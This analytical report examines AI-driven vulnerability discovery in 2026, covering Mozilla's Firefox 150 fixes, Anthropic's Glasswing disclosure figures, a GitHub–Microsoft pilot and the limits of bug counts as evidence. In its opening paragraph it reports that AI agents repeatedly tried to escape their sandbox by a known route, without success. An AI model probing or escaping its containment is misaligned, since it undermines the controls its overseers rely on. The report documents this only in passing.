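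Much of this pipeline relies on work that Mozilla funded years earlier, including its fuzzing and automated testing systems. The logs recorded many attempts by the agents to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used before, but every attempt failed because Mozilla had since closed that route with a change to Firefox's design. Other projects can use the tools that Mozilla has released as open source, but they would have to build the rest around their own code and procedures. Many kinds of software also lack a signal of failure as clear as a memory error.

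### 271 bugs in one release

Mozilla's engineers were already using this pipeline when they received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that they had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its low rating covers problems such as harmless crashes, which curl and Google would mostly treat as ordinary bugs. The number of vulnerabilities in the usual sense is therefore probably closer to 260.

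Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases that month. It gave only a rough breakdown for 111 of them, so three of the figures below are approximate.

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| The same pipeline with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
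| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

In 2025 Mozilla had typically fixed 20 to 30 a month. The Decoder gives the previous record as 76, in March 2026.

Outsiders supplied fewer than one in ten of the April fixes. Like Google, Mozilla has less reason to pay for a flaw that its own tools would soon find. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that Mozilla was already shifting its bug bounty incentives towards novel research and the most critical types of vulnerability, partly because AI-assisted reports were increasing.

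More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others worked on the pipeline, triage, testing and releases. Mozilla's engineers describe long days over several months, but they don't give the number of hours, the size of the security team or the bill for running the models. The invented case in the first section allowed eight hours for each accepted fix, including the recipient's time. At that rate, 423 fixes would take about 3,400 hours, or the full-time work of 20 people for a month. That is nearly three times what curl's seven security maintainers could supply in a month if they all worked on it full time.

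Mozilla coped by moving people from other work. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that executives at large technology companies have told Holley they expect to reassign thousands of engineers to similar work for months. Holley cautioned that many open-source maintainers have neither access to the tools nor the capacity to act on the findings.

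This is fairly strong evidence that the shortage of people matters more than the openness of the code. Mozilla received far more findings than curl, in code that was just as public, and fixed hundreds of them within a month. Its staff also controlled the flow of findings, because they chose which files to search and could tune the harness when it produced poor results, whereas most of curl's reports come from strangers who decide when to send them.

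### Why 316 bugs had three CVE entries

The CVE catalogue doesn't have a separate entry for each of the 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla gave each of the 22 vulnerabilities from the first campaign its own entry, as it normally does for flaws that outsiders report, but it grouped the flaws its own staff found. Firefox 150 had three group entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

| | Bugs | CVE entries |
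|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's campaign with Opus 4.6 | 22 | 22 |
| Bugs found inside Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 316 | 3 |

The 316 bugs include the 271 found with Mythos Preview and others that Mozilla's staff found by different means. (Firefox 150 also had three individual entries for flaws that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier.) Someone who counted only CVE entries would conclude that the second search found about a seventh as many bugs as the first, when it found more than twelve times as many.

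Mozilla has since begun giving every internally found memory-safety bug its own entry, according to its 13 October advisory, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Two weeks later Firefox 159 came out with 167 entries, 102 of them for flaws found by Mozilla's own staff, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Under the old rule, many of those 102 would have shared a few entries.

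Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security, because companies don't have to request entries for flaws they find themselves. By that measure, a company that finds and fixes a thousand flaws without cataloguing them would look safer than Mozilla. The difference in counts between the two releases therefore doesn't by itself show that Firefox became much less secure.

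### How much of the increase came from the model

Jacobs compares the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview to "just 22" found with Opus 4.6, as though only the model had changed. A simple method for estimating how many bugs a program contains shows that the two searches can't have been equal.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a stretch of stream. They catch some fish, remove them, and then fish again with the same effort. If the second catch is much smaller, they must have removed a large share of the fish the first time. For software, let *N* be the number of bugs at the start, *n*₁ the number found and fixed in the first search, and *n*₂ the number found in the second. If both searches find the same share of the bugs present at the time, then:

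*n*₁ ÷ *N* = *n*₂ ÷ (*N* − *n*₁)

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = *n*₁² ÷ (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

If a first search finds 100 bugs and a second finds 60, the estimated total is 100² ÷ (100 − 60), or 250 bugs. On that estimate, the first search found 40% of the bugs and the second found 40% of the remaining 150, which leaves 90.

For the two Firefox campaigns, the formula gives:

*N* = 22² ÷ (22 − 271) = 484 ÷ (−249) ≈ −1.9

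A program can't contain a negative number of bugs. The method assumes that both searches involve equal effort, in which case the second should find fewer bugs because fewer are left. New code could add some bugs between the searches, but hardly enough to explain a twelvefold increase, so the second search must have been far more thorough.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much more. Firefox must have contained at least the 293 bugs that the two campaigns found. Leaving aside new code and fixes from other sources, the ratio between the shares they found is:

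(271 ÷ (*N* − 22)) ÷ (22 ÷ *N*)

This comes to 13.3 when *N* is 293, and it falls towards 12.3 as *N* grows. So any given bug was about 12 or 13 times as likely to be found in the second search as in the first, however many bugs Firefox contained. That factor combines the effects of the model, the harness, the computing time and the knowledge of the people in charge, and the formula can't separate them.

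Several of these did change. In the first campaign, an outside team spent two weeks looking mostly for crashes and began with a single part of the browser. In the second, Mozilla's own engineers ranked the files, ran many searches in parallel and used a harness they had already refined with Opus 4.6. That earlier model had itself found many more vulnerabilities once they put it in the new harness, which suggests that the harness accounts for part of the increase. Grinstead divides the credit between model and harness about equally, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*. That is the informed guess of somebody who helped to build the harness. (The Mythos scan of curl, a much smaller program, had led to only one confirmed vulnerability.)

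The April figures also don't show how much the new model itself contributed. The pipeline produced about 308 of that month's fixes with Mythos Preview and about 37 with other models, but Mozilla hasn't said how many searches it ran with each. If it gave most of its computing time to Mythos Preview, the extra searching would explain much of the difference.

Some readers noticed this problem immediately in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a short item on a Linux news site about Mozilla's announcement. One objected that nobody had run Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. Another asked how many false alarms Mozilla had discarded to arrive at 271. A third replied that Mozilla's developers were improving a browser, not writing an academic paper, and that their result was still useful to people deciding whether to adopt such a model. That is fair, but a project choosing between a better model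 and a better harness would need the comparison with Opus 4.6. Mozilla later explained how its pipeline discards findings it can't reproduce, but it didn't give the number of candidates, so outsiders can't calculate a confirmation rate for the second campaign.

A proper test would run both models in the same harness, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. Mozilla could do this fairly easily, since its engineers say swapping models in the finished pipeline is trivial. Mozilla could also reasonably estimate how many bugs remain by fixing the first set of bugs one model finds, then repeating the search with the same model.

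Even that estimate would probably be too low, because the formula treats all bugs as equally easy to find. The invented program from the previous section has 40 easy bugs and 60 hard ones. The first search finds 30, nearly all of them easy, and an identical second search finds only about 10 more. The formula then gives a total of about 46 bugs, when there are 100. A sharp fall in new findings may only mean that a tool has already found most of the flaws it is good at finding.

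Later searches of Firefox found more flaws. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found them all, and OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had found 81 flaws with a new model. Some of the 81 may be among those 41, and some may be in code written since April. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes with the findings, and Mozilla has begun shipping the updates.

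## Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft scan other people's code

Mozilla decided when to search Firefox and had engineers ready to fix what turned up. When a company scans somebody else's open-source code, it may have a great deal of money while the people doing the repairs have almost none. The largest published search of this kind is Anthropic's. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for Mythos Preview, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first to join. Anthropic also ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, and it publishes running totals of what became of the findings.

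### From 6,202 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical and the rest medium or low. The table covers only the high and critical group.

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | High or critical findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, on the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 |
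| Valid, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Valid and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reviewers judged 90.6% of the candidates they examined to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. The 530 reported bugs include 175 that Anthropic sent without review, relying on the model's rating, so they are not a subset of the 1,094. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of similar severity.

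Anthropic hired six security research firms to do nearly all the reviewing. Reviewers reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a detailed report. At the rates Pesoli and colleagues assume for checking, 1,752 reviews would cost between $88,000 and $876,000, which a volunteer project could not have paid. The true cost may be higher, since writing the reports also takes time.

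Some maintainers still asked Anthropic to slow down, because they were short of time and had to design a patch for each correct report. Others asked for everything the model had found, without waiting for a review. That makes sense for a team like Mozilla's, which can test a finding sooner than an outside firm can. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request.

Those requests make up most of the total. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches, across all severities, as of the same date. So about 71% of the reports had not been checked by a human. Subtracting the high and critical bugs leaves 1,066 less severe ones, of which 22 (2%) had been patched, so maintainers seem to have started with the most severe bugs.

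### Anthropic's three reasons, six months on

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows for a fix. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself and probably misses some. Finally, the reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

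The later totals on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) allow a test of the first reason. They cover all severities, so they are comparable with the earlier total of 23,019 candidates, not with the high and critical counts in the table above.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports sent unchecked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
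| Total reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but it is still low. The 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The 90-day window therefore no longer explains much of the low share, though some of the unpatched reports may have been duplicates or described flaws that somebody fixed quietly.

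The pace of patching supports the third reason. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. That works out at about 24 patches a week over the summer and 21 a week in the autumn. Anthropic more than tripled the number of reports between May and November, and maintainers went on fixing flaws at about the same speed. At 21 a week, they would need about four years to patch the 4,458 that were left. (Anthropic updates the dashboard in large batches and misses quiet fixes, so these rates are rough.)

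Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%. A response can be a rejection, but the gap between 71% and 12% suggests that much of the delay comes after somebody has read the report. Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only patched bugs, so it leaves out those taking longest.

Anthropic has a queue of its own. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, 4,147 more than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these were already known, but the company says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Garrity found 18 published findings that the projects had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

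Roughly a third of the unchecked reports also seem to have been duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 such reports in October but 3,225 in November. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated its others, along with some it had withdrawn. The maintainers who asked for everything had presumably been sorting through these on their own.

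### Do the reviewed findings represent the rest?

From the May sample, Anthropic estimated that the scans had already found nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It applied the rate among reviewed findings to all of them:

6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The firms did not draw their 1,752 findings at random. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first, and reviewers may also prefer those that come with a working demonstration. The estimate could therefore be off by more than the 140 or so in either direction that chance would cause in a random sample. If the other 4,450 findings held up at half the rate of those reviewed, the total would be about 2,500. The sample gives no basis for judging the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

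Anthropic could settle much of this by having a firm review a random sample of 300 unreviewed findings. The review would take perhaps 150 to 600 hours and give a confirmation rate accurate to within a few percentage points.

Anthropic counts a real finding as valid even if it is already known or the maintainer will not fix it, for instance because it lies outside what the project tries to protect against. The valid rate for all severities, which measures agreement with outside reviewers, had reached 94.2% by November. Maintainers can be much stricter. The curl team accepted only five of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner had flagged. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

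Maintainers also give lower severity ratings than Claude does. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the published findings that both had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms had kept a high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they confirmed in May, although the groups of findings differ. If maintainers would be as strict with the rest, the estimate of 3,900 is too high even if every flaw is real.

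Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and has been Anthropic's most persistent critic on these figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings, against 37,966 findings in total, or about 0.6%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the criticism with Anthropic's data, concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading.

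The percentage is a weak measure because nobody had sent most of the 37,966 candidates to a maintainer who could fix them. The share of reports that led to a patch is a fairer measure, and by the dashboard's count it is 12%. Garrity's stronger points are that the ledger and the dashboard give different totals for the flaws maintainers have fixed, and that fixes lag far behind findings on either count.

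VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, or 0.5%. That share doesn't look unusually low. Of roughly 95,000 CVEs in 2026, only about 200, or 0.2%, had reached the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck may count exploitation more broadly, though, and two cases are too few for a real comparison. The scans are also meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so a low share would be weak evidence against the project.

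### Companies that repair their own code

Patches come much faster when a company scans software it owns. Anthropic sells Claude Security to businesses, which use it to scan their code and draft fixes. In the first three weeks of its public beta, customers used the Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. This was roughly thirty times the patch rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

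The Glasswing partners mostly search their own software too. Within a month, the fifty or so partners had together found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the 2,000 bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

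Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 release, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. It had fixed more than 5,100 in 2026 up to that point. AI tools probably found many of them.

A company that scans its own software has advantages besides money. Like Mozilla, it controls the flow of findings, and it knows which inputs come from strangers and which settings its customers use. If the software runs only on its own servers, as much of Cloudflare's does, the company can install a repair without publishing anything or waiting for users to update. The maintainer of a public library has to publish the repair and wait for users to install it, however good the report was.

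The comparison is still loose. Anthropic gave no severity ratings for the 2,100 patched vulnerabilities, and a company may count a minor weakness in an internal tool as a vulnerability when an open-source project would call it a bug. Anthropic also didn't say how many findings those customers rejected or left unfixed, so there is no equivalent of the 12%. The customers had chosen to buy a scanner, presumably because they meant to act on the results, whereas most open-source projects simply received a report.

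A count of patches also includes any that don't work properly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a test in which Northwestern University researchers gave AI agents 112 real security bugs from open-source projects. Opus 4.7, the model behind the 2,100 patches, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but a third of those patches failed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix. One kind of bad patch throws an error whenever the input looks unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks legitimate uses. Engineers at the companies may have caught such mistakes, but checking for them takes staff.

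Ownership and staffing usually come together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The Linux kernel helps to separate them because no single company owns it, but companies pay many of its developers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system on the kernel. Of the 59 reports they sent, 38 (64%) had led to accepted fixes by 11 November. They also showed that eight of the flaws could give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, which must have helped to persuade the kernel's developers. Microsoft doesn't own the code either, so a shortage of staff seems to explain more of Anthropic's 12% than the lack of ownership.

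### Ninety-nine reports for six projects

Microsoft used a system called Codename MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness) on the kernel. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) explains how it works. One set of AI agents studies the code and flags possible flaws, and a second set tries to refute them. The system then groups findings that describe the same problem, and further agents try to prove that each flaw is real by triggering it. The more than 100 specialised agents run on several different models because Microsoft found that a suspected flaw is more likely to be real when another model fails to refute it.

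In November 2026 GitHub and Microsoft published the results of a pilot in which they used MDASH on six open-source projects. The search produced thousands of raw findings. The companies cut these to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to the maintainers (Wolf and Cochran 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's research team, GitHub Security Lab, removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the project. The checking took about two days per project.

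If one researcher handled each project, that is about 96 hours of work, or one hour per report sent. If all seven worked on each project, it is 672 hours, or nearly seven per report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing tool and one of the six projects, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, the maintainers would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports. Expert filtering probably saved more time than it took, and it shifted work from the maintainers to people whom Microsoft and GitHub pay.

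By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. They had accepted at least 56% of the reports, and the final figure could be much higher, since some of the other 44 may still have been waiting. Anthropic had by then sent each project an average of seven or eight reports and seen 12% patched. The pilot averaged more than 16 per project, so projects can evidently handle more reports if the sender has done more of the work.

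However, the six projects, which also include the web framework Express and the networking library Netty, were not typical. All had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, and together their software is downloaded more than 20 billion times a month. Such projects are more likely than most to have someone to review a patch promptly. The companies also had something to sell. Microsoft announced a successor to the MAI Cyber model at the same time, and GitHub is testing a service called Deep Scan that runs on MDASH, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).

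The companies' main lesson was that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck. A Netty maintainer agreed, and said that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. Although the projects already had proposed fixes to work from, they had released only a quarter of the repairs they had made, so most of their users were still exposed.

GitHub Security Lab has reached a similar view from its own audits with AI agents. Its researcher Peter Stöckli said in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that a person checks every report before it goes out, and that the team tries to handle false alarms itself. Its researchers usually send reports from their own accounts so that maintainers know whom to ask. They then answer questions, help with the fix and test it. Stöckli said maintainers fix 95% of what the lab reports, and he credited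 this combination.

### OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers

By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. On 8 October it announced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review. To join, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), maintainers submit a file that describes the project and provide a test environment without internet access. The service had received 116 applications by the time of the announcement.

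Each project Anthropic accepts gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email, then further scans from time to time. Maintainers can set which inputs the scanner treats as hostile and how it rates severity, which should help with the errors that annoyed curl's team. They can also pause the reports or leave the program. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding through its ordinary process.

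Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports an early test in which professional testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure and 11 were real but duplicates, and they rejected one. This result is much better than curl's, but the test left out medium and low findings, and all 45 vulnerabilities that curl received were medium or low. Each project also decides for itself what counts as a vulnerability, whatever testers working for Anthropic conclude.

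Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, and that an engineer could verify a report right away if it came with a working attack. His organisation has paid staff to do this checking. Anthropic says that the scanner is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to look into more, so it is least suited to the projects that most need help checking reports.

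| Task | Anthropic's reviewed reports | OSS Scanner | GitHub and Microsoft pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Outside firm | Maintainer | Microsoft researchers |
| Weed out known flaws and duplicates | Outside firm or Anthropic | Largely the maintainer | GitHub researchers |
| Propose a fix | Anthropic, where it can | The model, where it can | Microsoft researchers |
| Review, merge and release the fix | Maintainer | Maintainer | Maintainer |

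OSS Scanner saves Anthropic the work of the first two tasks. That is reasonable when the maintainers have asked for it and can check the findings faster. For other projects, Anthropic still aims, under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, to send human-reviewed reports at a pace that maintainers can manage. But the saving is large. If a maintainer needs 30 minutes to an hour to understand each finding, the 3,225 unchecked reports that Anthropic had sent by November would take 1,600 to 3,200 hours.

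Anthropic has also offered money, mostly as free use of its models. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for the whole effort, along with donations of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* added $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source projects or automate parts of that work. Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches as well as searching for vulnerabilities, but The Next Web (2026) pointed out that they only help projects that already have people to use them. The donations, which could pay for people, came to $4 million.

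## Claude Mythos Preview: what published findings reveal about a model

Anthropic scans open-source code partly to get flaws fixed, but it also uses the results as evidence about its models. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it cited the vulnerabilities the model had found as a reason not to release it to everyone. A list of such findings is good evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities but much weaker evidence of how it compares with other models, because the list's length also depends on how much the company spent, whom it employed and which software it searched.

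### What Anthropic published in April

In the system card, Anthropic reported scores on three tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, in which the model must retrieve hidden text from a practice system. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic ran on all ten attempts. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic built the third test from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model had to turn one of these crashes into a working attack on part of the browser, which ran without the sandbox and some other protections. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts.

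*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion post from Anthropic, describes the simple harness the company used to search real software for vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Each run then focused on one file, and the most promising files went first. At the end, another copy of the model read the reports and discarded minor problems.

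One flaw that Carlini and colleagues highlighted had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. The model also built working attacks, some of which combined several flaws. The researchers counted thousands of further candidates that the model rated high or critical. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

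Agreement had fallen by late May, when reviewers were upholding only 62.4% of the model's high or critical ratings, so the first 198 reports were probably not typical.

### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

Carlini and colleagues ran their harness on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. These runs produced the showcased flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

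It would be just as misleading to call the flaw a "$20,000 bug", a common shorthand that Pesoli and colleagues reject. They divide the total by the number of findings instead. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the average is at most:

$20,000 ÷ 48 ≈ $417

$20,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $833

That covers the search alone, not the checking or the OpenBSD developers' time.

The average doesn't show how much luck was involved either. Anthropic did not say how many of the thousand runs found the showcased flaw. Suppose each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The chance that a campaign of a thousand runs finds it at least once is then:

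1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

An identical campaign would miss the flaw 37% of the time, so two companies with the same model, harness and budget could easily end up with different findings to showcase. A 95% chance of finding the flaw would require about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000. A company that tried only a hundred runs would have less than a 10% chance, so its failure would be weak evidence about its model.

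Anthropic gave at least a rough idea of the effort spent on OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The FFmpeg work took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. For the thousands of other candidate vulnerabilities, Anthropic reported how many there were but not the number of runs or the cost.

A similar problem affects counts for the whole industry. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, looks at high and critical CVEs from 21 large organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with Project Glasswing's free model credits. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on them.

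### The harness and the people using it

Carlini and colleagues used the same harness as in their earlier searches, so a better harness can't explain what they found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that Mozilla had found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. A better harness may explain part of that increase, because Mozilla's engineers had taken over from Anthropic's between the two searches and built a new one.

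Pesoli and colleagues argue that when engineers build a harness around one kind of bug, some of the ability to find it lies in the harness rather than the model. Memory errors suit this approach because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly for that reason and partly because their team had long experience exploiting them. They had not yet seen a false alarm in FFmpeg. A flaw that lets the wrong user approve a payment is different, because the program does exactly what its code says and nothing crashes. Success with memory errors is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice such a flaw.

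Automatic confirmation also affects what a company counts as success. Carlini and colleagues call all 112 of Anthropic's first Firefox reports true positives, although Mozilla accepted only 22 of them as vulnerabilities.

### The software searched

Mythos Preview helped find one confirmed vulnerability in curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, and 271 since-fixed bugs in the much larger Firefox. Readers cannot predict from either number what the model would find in another program.

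Ranking models by the number of bugs they find also makes later models look worse, because earlier searches leave fewer bugs to find. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity bugs for Firefox 150, and OpenAI's newer model later found 81. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 high severity. Mozilla had already fixed the 180 and many others before OpenAI's search, and several other models had searched the code, so finding 81 more may well have been harder.

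One or two targets can determine the result of even a controlled test. Anthropic noticed that nearly every successful attack in its Firefox 147 test used the same two bugs, so it repeated the test without them. hugobowne's summary of the card's charts, in *Section 3*, gives the results.

| Firefox 147 test | All bugs | Without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full control | 72.4% | 4.4% |
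| Mythos Preview, partial or full control | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, partial or full control | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, partial or full control | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Removing two bugs from the test cut Mythos Preview's rate of full control by more than nine-tenths and reversed the order of Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had been wasting attempts on those two bugs, which looked promising but which it couldn't exploit. Mythos Preview came first in both versions. Companies usually showcase results from a single set of targets, and readers can't repeat the search without the two best targets to see how much the success rate depends on them.

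### Old bugs and chosen examples

Carlini and colleagues chose the flaws in their post because they found them particularly interesting. That is a sensible way to explain what a model can do, but it leaves out typical findings. Two of the three flaws they described in most detail were also very old, which helps make a finding memorable.

Pesoli and colleagues consider age a poor measure of a finding's quality, because an old flaw may sit in code that no attacker can reach, while one introduced two weeks ago may let a stranger take over a machine. They add that someone may already have known about an old flaw. Governments, brokers and private researchers have searched this kind of software for more than twenty years, and they don't publish everything they find.

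The showcased examples support the point about severity. The OpenBSD flaw could crash a machine, which is serious for a network operator, but Anthropic did not claim it gave an attacker control. Carlini and colleagues say the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. The oldest flaw found in curl, from 2001, was medium severity at most.

A flaw's age is meaningful when many people have searched the same code. Researchers have written entire papers on fuzzing video libraries such as FFmpeg, and none of that testing caught the flaw, which is fair evidence that the model can notice things fuzzers miss. The evidence comes from the amount of earlier testing, because a flaw could survive just as long in a library that nobody had examined.

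### Findings that are still secret

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found by April were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues could describe almost none of them. For some of those they withheld, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then use the hash to check that the document existed in April. They admit that the hash alone doesn't show what a document contains, and that the document could even be empty.

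In May Anthropic called disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what AI models can do. The lag is long compared with the time between models. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the April announcement, the 135 days ended on 20 August, but the company released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. Comparing public lists therefore favours older models, because maintainers have had more time to fix the flaws those models found.

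### Two invented labs

These problems can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose two labs search the same software. A run succeeds if it finds a real new vulnerability, and no two runs find the same one. Lab A can afford ten times as many runs as lab B, but has enough staff to check only 150 of its findings.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 4% |
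| Vulnerabilities found | 200 | 40 |
| Checked and published | 150 | 40 |
| Published per 1,000 runs | 15 | 40 |

Lab A publishes almost four times as many vulnerabilities as Lab B, though B's model succeeds twice as often. The published list makes A's model look better, and it also leaves out a quarter of what A's model found.

If A switches to a model as good as B's, it finds 400 vulnerabilities but still publishes 150, so outsiders see no improvement. If A instead keeps its old model and hires more people to check the results, it publishes 200, and outsiders may think the model has improved. Once checking limits what a company can publish, the number of published findings mostly reflects how many people it has checking them. Anthropic was probably in that position in 2026, when its models produced candidate vulnerabilities much faster than people could review them.

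A buyer would need to know the cost of a run as well as the success rate. If a run with B's model costs more than twice as much as one with A's, A pays less for each vulnerability it finds.

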